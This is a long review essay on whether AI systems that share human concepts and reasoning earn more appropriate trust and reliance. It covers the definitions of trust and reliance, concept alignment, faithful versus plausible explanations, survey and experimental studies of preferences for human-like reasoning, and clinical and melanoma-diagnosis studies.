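# Human-like concepts and reasoning in AI: their effect on trust, reliance, bias detection and liability

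## What does it mean to trust an AI, and for an AI to match human understanding?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on diagnoses, loans, legal questions and computer code. People can rarely check all of this advice, so they have to judge when to follow it. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human–computer interaction often suggest that people trust a system more readily if it seems to think as they do. Some designers have therefore built systems that use human concepts or give reasons in ordinary language. Supporters say such systems also make bias easier to find and legal liability easier to assign. Whether these claims hold depends on what "trust" and "thinking alike" mean, and writers on the subject use both terms loosely.

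### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. The definition came out of research on autopilots and factory controllers, and much of the later work starts from it. This vulnerability is essential, so a doctor who already knows the diagnosis and glances at the computer's answer out of curiosity is not trusting it.

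Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See put several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust the office software but follow it because the queue is long.

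Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), also much cited, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See would class as an intention. The difference matters little for experiments with AI, and the two definitions are easy to combine. People trust an AI system when they are willing to be vulnerable to its errors because they expect it to do well.

People rely on automated systems both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. AI researchers call the crew's failure overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong, and the operators' failure underreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues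 (2025) stress that overreliance is a behavior, regardless of how people feel about the system.

### Three users of the same AI

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. User A follows all its answers. User B follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. User C follows 80 answers picked at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong.

| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Share of advice followed | Final answers right (of 100) |
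|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| B | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |

A would probably give the AI the highest trust rating. B relies on it less than A does, and better. So a design change that moves people from B's behaviour to A's would raise trust scores and lower accuracy. (B's 92 depends on the yes-or-no format, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more options B would gain less.)

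C shows that a moderate level of reliance does not guarantee appropriate trust either. Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches the system's ability, and C appears to meet this standard, with 80% reliance on an AI that is 80% accurate. But C lacks specificity, their word for trust that tracks ability from one function or moment to the next. Appropriate trust requires specificity because it must follow the system's real ability closely enough that people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

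### When trust is warranted

B must be picking up on something that separates the AI's good answers from its bad ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. On the face of it, nobody should trust it. But if an explanation of its behaviour shows that it does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, a user can tell when to believe it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

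Jacovi and colleagues conclude that people always trust an AI to keep a particular contract, meaning a stated or implied commitment such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. An AI is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to keep it, and trust is warranted only if that ability causes the trust. Someone who trusts a diagnostic program because of its polished screens has unwarranted trust, even if the program performs well every time they use it. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system worse or better, and measuring it again. The more trust rises and falls with the system's ability, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues described methods for checking this as underdeveloped at the time.

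Warranted trust can come from a system's track record, as with a doctor who has made correct diagnoses for years. This is extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the decision process itself, as with a doctor who backs each claim with respectable studies. It requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons, and that reasoning must agree with the user's prior view of how such decisions should be made. A layperson with no view on how to read a biopsy therefore cannot have intrinsic trust in a program that reads biopsies, however simple the program is.

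The case for AI that matches human understanding rests on intrinsic trust. But a system can warrant extrinsic trust without resembling a human in any way, provided that someone has tested it on the right cases.

### What a match can consist of

Suppose a program receives photographs of skin lesions and recommends either a biopsy or leaving the lesion alone. A dermatologist who says the program judges lesions as she does could mean several things, and almost any of them could be true without the others.

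She might mean that the program uses her concepts. Concept alignment is the degree to which a model divides up the world as people do, so here the program would represent an irregular border or uneven colour as such. But it could represent both just as she does and still base its decisions almost entirely on diameter, which none of her colleagues would accept. It would then lack cognitive alignment, which means reaching decisions by steps and considerations that she recognises as her own.

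Decisions can agree even when the concepts and reasoning behind them differ. Suppose clinics tend to lay a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, and the program has come to depend on rulers. Its recommendations will match the dermatologist's most of the time, which is decision alignment, but it will share none of her concepts or reasoning. Or the program might cite border and colour, which she also considers, but recommend a biopsy where she would wait, because its designers set a lower threshold for referral. That is reason alignment without decision alignment. Reason alignment concerns only the justification given, so even the program that depends on rulers could have it if someone added a module that prints "irregular border" under every referral.

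An AI can also resemble people in the mistakes it makes. Melanomas with little pigment are hard for dermatologists to spot, and a program that misses the same ones has high error similarity, even if it uses an entirely different method. Such a program may feel familiar to a dermatologist, but it is of limited use as a second opinion because it is wrong on the same cases she is. She would gain more from complementarity, where the program is right on the cases people tend to get wrong and the two together could do better than either alone.

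Finally, the program's behaviour may fit her expectations even if its concepts and reasoning are unlike hers. If the ruler program fails whenever the ruler is missing, the clinic's staff may notice within a week and ignore its output on those photographs. It is more dangerous when a program shares her concepts and weighs them as she does, but still occasionally fails on a lesion that any student would get right. If she assumes that what is easy for people is easy for the program, which is known as human projection, she will not check those cases.

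### Must shared concepts come first?

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems need to share human concepts before they can share human values, and that the debate on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, has overlooked this step. Concepts come first because people use them to state their values. For example, a rule against hitting pedestrians protects only the people a car's software classifies as pedestrians. Rane and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber that killed a person crossing away from a crosswalk, a situation for which, they say, the system had no concept. They also cite an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow behind them.

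The same problem arises between people. A young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one will insist that the tall glass holds more, because the child has no concept of volume. The child and the adult may then be unable to agree on what is fair, even if both want fair shares.

Sharing a language also does not prove that people and an AI share concepts. The paper uses an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the speaker does fits all three meanings. Similarly, a chatbot could speak fluent English without meaning the same things by its words as people do.

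This last step is weaker than it seems. Quine's argument applies to any two speakers, so it cannot by itself show that an AI is harder to understand than a neighbour. Rane and colleagues add that people share senses, experience and culture, which make it safe to assume that a neighbour's concept of "apple" is close enough to our own. That is reasonable, but how far a given model's concepts differ from ours, and whether the difference matters for the job, then become empirical questions. "Before" is also a strong word, because the adult and the child could settle on fair shares without a shared concept of volume, by each taking one full cup of the same size. The argument is most convincing where nobody can find such a workaround, as with the car.

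### Whose concepts?

The phrase "human concepts" is vague because people have different concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that a representation is interpretable only relative to a particular person's vocabulary. For example, a doctor may need an explanation to include the word "intraepithelial", which the patient would not understand.

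They make this precise with a kind of game. Imagine that the dermatologist has a set of knobs, one for each concept she uses: border, colour, size. She turns a knob, the lesion changes accordingly, and she watches the program's internal variables on a screen. If she can work out which variable goes with which knob, she can give it the same name and rely on the name afterwards. In the simplest version, where she can change each concept without disturbing the others, every variable M that she is supposed to read must have the form

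M = μ(H, N)

where H is a single one of her concepts, N is independent random noise, and μ is a function that, averaged over the noise, only rises or only falls as H rises.

The "single concept" condition rules out a variable that blends border with colour. Researchers call a representation that meets this condition disentangled, and have often linked disentanglement to interpretability. Marconato and colleagues show that disentanglement is not enough for interpretability. A variable could depend only on the border but give its values in a confusing order, such as 0.5 for a smooth border, 0.9 for a slightly ragged one and 0.3 for a very ragged one. The dermatologist would struggle to read such a variable, which is why μ must not change direction.

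Marconato and colleagues' framework also accounts for concept leakage, a defect in which a variable labelled as one concept also carries information about another. For example, a variable labelled "irregular border" might also carry information about whether there is a ruler in the picture. It may score well against expert labels for borders, but an explanation that cites it will still mislead. They prove that a representation aligned in their sense cannot leak in this way. Leakage matters most for concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named features and then base their answer on them.

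Even perfect alignment does not guarantee understanding, they point out, because a tired or overloaded reader can misread a good explanation. Understanding requires only rough agreement on the concepts that appear in the explanations. This makes Rane and colleagues' demand somewhat easier to meet, because a skin-lesion program and its user need to agree about borders but not about unrelated concepts such as juice.

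### Plausible and faithful explanations

Most users never see a model's internal variables, only an explanation of its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) ties plausibility to human likeness by defining a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning. The add-on module that prints "irregular border" produces plausible but unfaithful explanations. "Ruler at lower left" would be faithful but implausible, because no dermatologist would accept it as a reason.

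Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases where a convincing explanation has nothing to do with how the program reached its prediction. For example, a judge sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning, and the defendant's liberty may depend on it.

Explanations can help people decide better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to believe it when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights show what drove the answer. Users could reach B's score with such a system and know nothing about how it works. For the same reason, asking people to rate explanations measures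 only plausibility.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model is correct.

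Faithfulness is harder to measure. A common test deletes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues explain that this works poorly with large language models, because a model may keep its answer by relying on background knowledge, or change it because a comma is missing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who reads the explanation "ruler at lower left" can predict that cropping out the ruler will change the recommendation. This criterion ties faithfulness to what a user needs, which is to know what to expect from the model. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all such tests remain proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

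### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behavior, which they can observe directly. Many studies have used one word for both. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments from 2019 on whether explanations raise trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and reported that trust went up. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and found no effect. The two results need not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust. The paper also cites a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

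The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's. It also counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. To avoid this, researchers can ask participants to answer before they see the advice and measure how often those who disagreed with it change their answer, which is called the switch fraction. For numerical judgements, researchers use weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. A dermatologist who puts the risk of cancer at 20%, sees the program's estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.25.

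None of these measures depends on whether the AI was right. Two newer ones do, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for them. Suppose B first answered the 100 questions alone and got 78 right. The AI was right on 80 questions. B had first answered 20 of those wrong and switched to the AI's answer on 16, so B's relative AI reliance is 16/20, or 0.8. The AI was wrong on the other 20 questions. B had first answered 18 of those right and kept the right answer on 16, so B's relative self-reliance is 16/18, or about 0.89. User A, starting from the same answers, would score 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance.

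Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Ten used the approach behind these two scores, and another ten looked only at whether people ended up following right and wrong advice. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly laypeople or crowd workers, so there is little evidence on dermatologists and judges.

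Another measure of trust, taken from economics, is willingness to pay, the amount a participant would give up to have a system's advice or to have one system over another. When real money is at stake, a careless answer costs the participant money. But people also pay for speed and reassurance, so they might well pay more for one system than another for reasons other than trust.

All the behavioural measures work best when the AI gives one answer that is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with a language model are seldom like that. A user may accept one argument and reject another over twenty turns, or ask for career advice that has no correct answer. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the model's text users keep after editing, planting errors to see whether users catch them, and following up days or weeks later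 to find out how things went.

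## Do people say they want an AI that reasons as they do?

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, knew of no earlier study that had asked people directly whether they want an AI that thinks like them, so they surveyed 150 people in the United States.

### Three AIs of equal accuracy

Participants read about three kinds of AI. A process-hidden AI gives no accurate account of how it reached its answer. A machine-reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own. A human-reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and it is designed to approach a problem as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. Participants were told to assume that all three were equally accurate on average.

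86.6% of participants said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. Participants then chose among the three, or picked "no preference", for 16 specific uses. A statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning AI in only five: advising on a moral dilemma, deciding the participant's own parole or bail, choosing which dying patient gets a ventilator, choosing which patient gets a kidney, and choosing whom a missile should target.

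That list did not include steering the missile to its target, emails, loans, job applications, restaurants or search and rescue. Participants leaned towards the machine-reasoning AI for software errors, investment risk and credit card fraud. They were least likely to care which AI they got for weather forecasts and team meetings.

A majority is a demanding standard when there are four possible answers, so five out of 16 is less meagre than it sounds. Which uses reached a majority is more informative than how many did. All five involve a judgement about what someone deserves or whose life comes first, which people can't check in the way they can check whether a software error has gone away or whether it rained.

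Keswani and colleagues asked in more detail about two life-and-death cases. In one, the participant is a hospital administrator who uses an AI to allocate kidneys when staff are short. In the other, the participant's self-driving car faces an unavoidable accident and must prioritize either its passengers or a fallen cyclist. Most participants called accuracy essential in both cases. Over 25% also called it essential that the AI decide much as they would "with sufficient time and information", and another 25% called this very desirable.

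More than half gave one of those two ratings to truthful explanations, to explanations that are easy to understand, and to a way of adjusting the AI's reasoning. More than half also wanted the AI to correct errors and biases they would be prone to themselves. These people want an AI that reasons as they would without those errors and biases, which is also what Keswani and colleagues propose. They give the example of a hiring manager who values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. An AI trained on the manager's choices would learn the same habit, while the AI they propose would follow the reasoning the manager endorses.

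Participants also thought of low-stakes and high-stakes situations and rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would affect their trust in an AI in those situations. The rating for an AI that decides as they would was 0.37 points higher when stakes were high, the smallest rise among the five. The rating for clear explanations rose by 0.80 points.

### What the survey can establish

The 86.6% figure is weak evidence that people want an AI that reasons as they do, because participants could answer yes if they imagined a single scenario where they would want one. Participants who used AI more were more likely to say yes, but no more likely to choose the human-reasoning AI for the 16 listed uses. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants had other uses in mind.

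The description of the human-like AI was also more flattering. It was said to reason like a thoughtful, informed person, while another AI reasoned in a way that was "unfamiliar or foreign". Nobody told participants that the foreign reasoning was careful or thorough, or that human reasoning has blind spots. Participants would probably have liked the human-like AI less if it had been described as reasoning like an average person in a hurry.

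The descriptions also linked human-like reasoning with being easy to understand, since foreign reasoning sounds hard to follow. When participants explained when they would want the human-reasoning AI, many asked only for an explanation. One wrote, "I always would want an explanation that I can understand". A machine-reasoning AI with clear explanations might satisfy this person. Another participant had to present results to corporate stakeholders who distrust unfamiliar reasoning, so it was the stakeholders, rather than the user, who needed the reasoning to be familiar.

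A ranking task in the same survey better separates a preference for human-like reasoning from a preference for clarity. For the kidney and car cases, participants ranked six systems that differed in how easy they were to understand and whether the user could modify them. They ranked a human-reasoning AI with both advantages first. A human-reasoning AI that was easy to understand but impossible to modify came second, ahead of a machine-reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modifiable. Participants were therefore willing to give up control to get the more familiar reasoning, which is the survey's best evidence that people value human-like reasoning in itself. However, the wording tilted the choice by describing the modifiable machine's reasoning as "fundamentally different from the one you would want to use".

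The assumption that both systems are equally accurate is also a problem, because in practice they often are not, and people rarely know when they are. Keswani and colleagues accept that people might prefer a dramatically more accurate tool, but they did not measure how much accuracy people would give up for an AI that reasons as they do. Someone who prefers the human-reasoning AI when both systems get 80 cases in 100 right may choose the other system if it gets 85 right.

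The second problem is that equal accuracy means little in most of the domains where a majority preferred the human-reasoning AI. For example, there is no established correct answer to who should get the last ventilator. Keswani and colleagues dealt with this in the ranking task by defining accuracy as agreement with the decisions the participant would make, given enough time and information. That makes the task clearer, but it also means that every system ranked already had decision alignment. The rankings therefore show what people want in addition to agreement, not whether they would choose shared reasoning over it.

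### Should trust depend on reasoning or on performance?

Keswani and colleagues use the survey to argue that researchers should develop methods for building cognitively aligned AI, which reasons as its user would. They say some people, organisations or governments may allow only this kind of AI to act for them when the stakes are high, so a lack of it will hold back adoption. They do not claim that such AI is always best.

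The paper gives several reasons why people might want an AI that reasons as they do. Users who understand a system's reasoning can better predict where it will fail. People tend to interpret others' thinking by comparison with their own, so familiar reasoning should take less effort to follow, although according to the paper nobody has tested this directly. Some users may also want an AI that acts for them in moral matters to act for the right reasons. The paper also cites related findings, including that dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped with their own, and that people forgive an AI's errors more readily if they consider its principles sound.

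Current methods mostly learn from people's choices and ignore how people make them. Many models of moral choice, for example, assume that people give each factor a weight and add up the total. When researchers interviewed people about their decisions, many described rules with thresholds instead. A person might always give priority to a patient with less than a month to live, whatever the other factors. A weighted sum could reproduce most of this person's decisions and still predict the wrong one for an unusual patient.

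Some critics think an AI need not reason as people do if its judgements are good. Korteling and colleagues, whom the paper quotes, wrote in 2021 that trust in an AI "should be primarily based on its objective performance". Other critics expect cognitive alignment to reduce accuracy too much. Keswani and colleagues reply that there is no principled reason why alignment must reduce accuracy, and that early attempts have not always done so.

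Their reply to the performance view is more limited. They agree that accuracy is one of the most important reasons to trust an AI and that many uses do not require cognitive alignment. But they say that in some important settings people want an AI to think like them or would benefit if it did, particularly if they could then correct its mistakes. Evidence that people want this would not show that their trust is justified, which is what the performance view is about, because familiar reasoning may be no more reliable.

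The survey's pattern suggests a better reply, which is that trust can rest on performance only where performance can be measured, as with a weather model. A program that allocates kidneys can have a record of how many patients survived, but no record can show whether it should have favoured the youngest patient or the one who had waited longest. For that part of the decision, people can assess little else besides the program's reasons. Bail falls in between, because a court can count how many released defendants reoffend but cannot use that count alone to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

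This argument supports shared values more clearly than shared steps of reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* explains delegation without referring to those steps. It holds that a rational person weighs how closely an agent's values match their own against how accurate its beliefs are and what it has the power to do. Trusting an agent with every possible problem requires near-perfect agreement in values and complete confidence in its beliefs, which is rare. If that is right, a hospital could reasonably use an imperfectly aligned program that only ranks kidney patients, provided it is accurate enough.

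### Shared reasons or a shared recommendation?

Jana Schaich Borg, a co-author of the survey, also worked on *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that separates an AI's reasons from its recommendations. In the experiment, 121 people in the United States and Britain chose among three AI advisors.

Participants first filled in a standard 21-item questionnaire about their values, rating how similar the person described in each item was to them. Their answers produced scores for values such as benevolence (care for people close to you), achievement, security and self-direction. The researchers then presented eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two of these values against each other. In one, the user is behind on a work presentation and has to decide whether to go to their best friend Maya's 30th birthday party.

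For each dilemma, the researchers had a language model write four replies, one for each pairing of a value with an option. Each participant saw three of the four, depending on their scores. If they scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision their values favoured and assigned the replies as follows.

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices over all eight dilemmas |
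|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Go to the party | Maya has always been there for you | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | Go to the party | Handling both commitments builds your reputation | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | Stay home and prepare | You cannot be a warm friend when you are exhausted | 40% |

After reading the three replies side by side, participants said which advisor they would want to ask if they faced such a decision. They chose the reason-aligned advisor, which shared their values but recommended the opposite option, more often than the fully aligned advisor (by 8.3 percentage points) and the decision-aligned one (by 10.1 points). Both differences were statistically significant.

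Park and colleagues suggest that people value an alternative that appeals to what they care about, like a devil's advocate who shares their values. The question they asked fits this reading, because people can want to ask an advisor without wanting to follow its advice. Someone who already leans towards going to the party may well want to hear the case for staying home. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants were looking for another perspective, since they recorded only which advisor people selected.

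Participants could also have produced these numbers without considering the advisors' reasons. Two of the three advisors always recommended the same option, so they competed for the same supporters. Suppose participants simply picked an advisor that recommended the option they thought best, which was the value-favoured option 60% of the time. The two advisors recommending it would split that 60% and get about 30% each, and the third would get 40%, which is close to the actual result of 31%, 29% and 40%.

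A fairer test of shared reasons compares the two advisors that gave the same recommendation. The fully aligned advisor beat the decision-aligned one by only 1.9 points, a difference well within what chance could produce. Participants may not have noticed much difference between the two advisors. When Park and colleagues showed other readers pairs of replies that recommended the same option, the readers rated them 3.02 on average, on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons). The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether people want an AI to share their reasons.

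Some participants may have preferred the reason-aligned advisor simply because they agreed with the options it defended. Nobody asked them what they would do in each dilemma, and a questionnaire about values is a rough guide to that. Of the 121 participants, 107 put care and fairness above achievement and power. For most of them, the reason-aligned advisor used care or fairness to defend options such as staying home to work or taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. Many people who value care and fairness would take that job. The preference for this advisor was also stronger in dilemmas of this type. When participants explained which advisor they liked best overall, 31 of 95 said that it matched their own views, and nearly equal numbers of these 31 had chosen each of the three advisors.

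### From asking for advice to handing over the decision

In the last part of the experiment, participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment, apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities or screening job applicants. They did not see what the advisors would say. Participants no longer preferred the reason-aligned advisor to the fully aligned one. Preferences shifted 12.9 points towards the fully aligned advisor, but its resulting 6-point lead could have been due to chance, so no advisor was a clear favourite.

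Participants could now also refuse all three. They did so 12% of the time when choosing whom to consult, 27% when choosing who should draft a message for them to review, and 38% when choosing who should act on their behalf. The consulting and acting choices involved the same six tasks, so a difference in tasks cannot explain the gap between those two figures. Participants refused to let any advisor act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for decisions affecting other people (40%).

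People with firmer values refused more often, at least for consulting and drafting. The third of participants whose scores differed most between the competing values chose no advisor in 41% of drafting choices, against 16% for the third whose scores differed least. If matching a person's values were enough for an advisor to be chosen, the people with firmer values should have been the easiest to satisfy. However, the choices were all hypothetical, and participants had only eight short replies from each advisor to judge by.

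The US military research agency DARPA has studied delegation in medical triage, where medics decide which casualties to treat first. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) points out that these decisions often have no single right answer and that experts disagree about them. Summerville, Marti and colleagues ran an early study in this line of research, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (2025). According to Keswani and colleagues, it found that both crowd workers and military triage experts were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI that they perceived as deciding the way they would. But people who already trust a system may assume that it decides as they do, so this finding doesn't show that perceived likeness causes trust.

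McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured likeness separately in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They tested 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, on four tendencies: how much they consider a patient's blame for the situation, how much they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with those they have. Participants then saw decisions by AIs that matched their profile to different degrees and rated their trust in each.

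Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned AI or an unadjusted one, they picked the aligned AI 85% of the time. Both results can hold because a slight preference is enough to decide a choice between two options. McVay and colleagues describe these as forced choices, so the 85% doesn't measure how many participants would have preferred to decide for themselves. Participants also judged the AIs by their decisions. The study is therefore evidence that people delegate to an AI that shares their priorities and decides accordingly, but it doesn't show whether the AI also has to reason as they do.

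Some differences in priorities may matter more than others. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which medics said they would delegate to a human colleague who took more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put their own group first. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, ran trials with DARPA in October 2025 to explore whether military medics delegate more readily when the person or AI shares their priorities.

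### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians in three recent studies responded to prototypes or mock alerts, which are closer to real use than a one-line description. They wanted AI to use familiar information but also to tell them something new.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a program that predicts when treatment will fail. Many looked first for the patient's viral load and count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, because they use these numbers themselves. They also wanted the program to take account of homelessness, insurance and family support, partly because they consider these factors themselves and partly because they can act on them. One participant said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that would be the thing to fix.

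A program that only repeats what clinicians already know is of little use to them. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study said, "I don't need a risk assessment". This participant could get that from the viral load and wanted help with the next step. Another would open the explanation only if the program's estimate differed from their own. Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians compare an AI's prediction with their own judgement and want an explanation mainly when the two conflict.

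*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments in Atlanta. An AI's alignment with clinical judgement was highly important to 84% of them, though more gave high importance to avoiding workflow disruption (91%) and improving patient outcomes (88%). The survey did not distinguish between an AI that reaches the clinician's conclusions and one that reasons as the clinician does, and "alignment with clinical judgement" could mean either. Of the respondents, 79% said that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust, but this is their opinion, not a measurement of trust.

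Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. 75% of the clinicians said they would trust an AI's recommendations for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% would for critically ill patients in intensive care. In an interview with Darla and colleagues, an emergency physician said that an ideal AI would "reinforce what I already thought, or help me think in a new way". Designing an AI that does both may be hard, because one that usually agrees with the physician has few chances to suggest anything new.

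A small Danish study most clearly shows the risk of trusting an AI because it agrees with you. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic. The psychologists tried a model that uses patients' questionnaire answers to predict whether they need treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It combines the answers into scores like those the psychologists already use. One psychologist said the model "thinks the same way as a Screener does" but not as a clinician does, and would trust it to screen patients but not to diagnose them. Another said they had come to "trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me".

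Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement of this kind may encourage confirmation bias. The model's training makes the problem worse, because it used past patients and the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for them, so the model was built to agree with people like the participants. If the clinic tends to miss a certain condition, the model will probably miss it too, and the psychologists will take its agreement as confirmation. The model averaged 79% correct across the four conditions, but "correct" meant matching the clinic's choice, so the score would not reveal errors that the model shared with the clinic. The participants had not seen data on the model's validity, and their willingness to use it in future depended on such evidence.

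The model was especially helpful with a patient whose questionnaire scores were all low. Several of the psychologists overlooked an answer in which the patient reported a phobia until the model's explanation pointed to it.

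## Does trust rise when an AI gives the reasons its user would give?

The psychologists at the Danish online clinic trusted a model partly because it reached the same conclusions as they did. To test whether shared reasons also raise trust, researchers need cases where the AI and the user agree on the answer but not always on the reasons for it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) analyzed such cases. It is the source of Keswani and colleagues' evidence that dermatologists trust an AI more when its explanations overlap with their own.

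### A program that names dermatologists' features

Chanda and colleagues built a program that distinguishes melanoma, the cause of most skin cancer deaths, from ordinary moles. They started with a list of features that dermatologists already use. Its signs of melanoma include grey patterns, thick branched lines and black dots at the edge of the lesion, while a single pattern in a single colour suggests a mole. Fourteen dermatologists then went through 3,611 magnified photographs with known diagnoses, picked the features that justified each diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

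The program learned to predict these features rather than the diagnosis itself. It reports a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, a rule similar to a checklist that dermatologists use. Its explanation names each feature, outlines the relevant area of the photograph and shows the clinician how strong the evidence is. The program was no less accurate than an ordinary network trained without the dermatologists' annotations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81%, against 80% for the ordinary network.

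The 116 clinicians who finished the study were nearly all dermatologists or trainees. Each diagnosed the same set of 15 images in three phases, at least two weeks apart. In the first phase they also chose features from the list to explain their own diagnoses.

| Phase | What the clinician received | Clinicians' balanced accuracy | Mean trust in the AI's diagnosis (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help | 66.2% | Not asked |
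| 2 | The AI's diagnosis | 72.3% | About 6.7 |
| 3 | The AI's diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | About 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis made clinicians more accurate, but the further gain from adding explanations was small enough to be due to chance. The explanations did produce statistically significant increases in confidence and trust. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% for confidence and 17.5% for trust, but these figures make the changes sound larger than they were. Trust rose by roughly a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, or about 3.5%. The 17.5% is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images. Such averages are biased upwards, because a move from 2 to 4 counts as a 100% rise and a move from 4 to 2 as only a 50% fall.

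The explanations may not account for the full quarter of a point. Every participant saw them in the last phase, while diagnosing the same lesions for the third time, so there was no group without explanations to compare against. No group saw a different kind of explanation either, such as a heatmap, so the study can't show that dermatologists' own features raise trust more than other explanations would.

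Clinicians' agreement with the program's diagnoses also rose slightly when explanations were added, from 77.1% to 79.5%. On images that the program got wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this change was not statistically significant. If the program was right on 81% of the images, agreement with its right answers rose from about 80% to about 82%. These results show no sign that the explanations helped clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones, as appropriate trust requires.

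A follow-up did find that explanations improved accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations. The researchers suggest that explanations helped this time because participants had less to do, the program was more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation.

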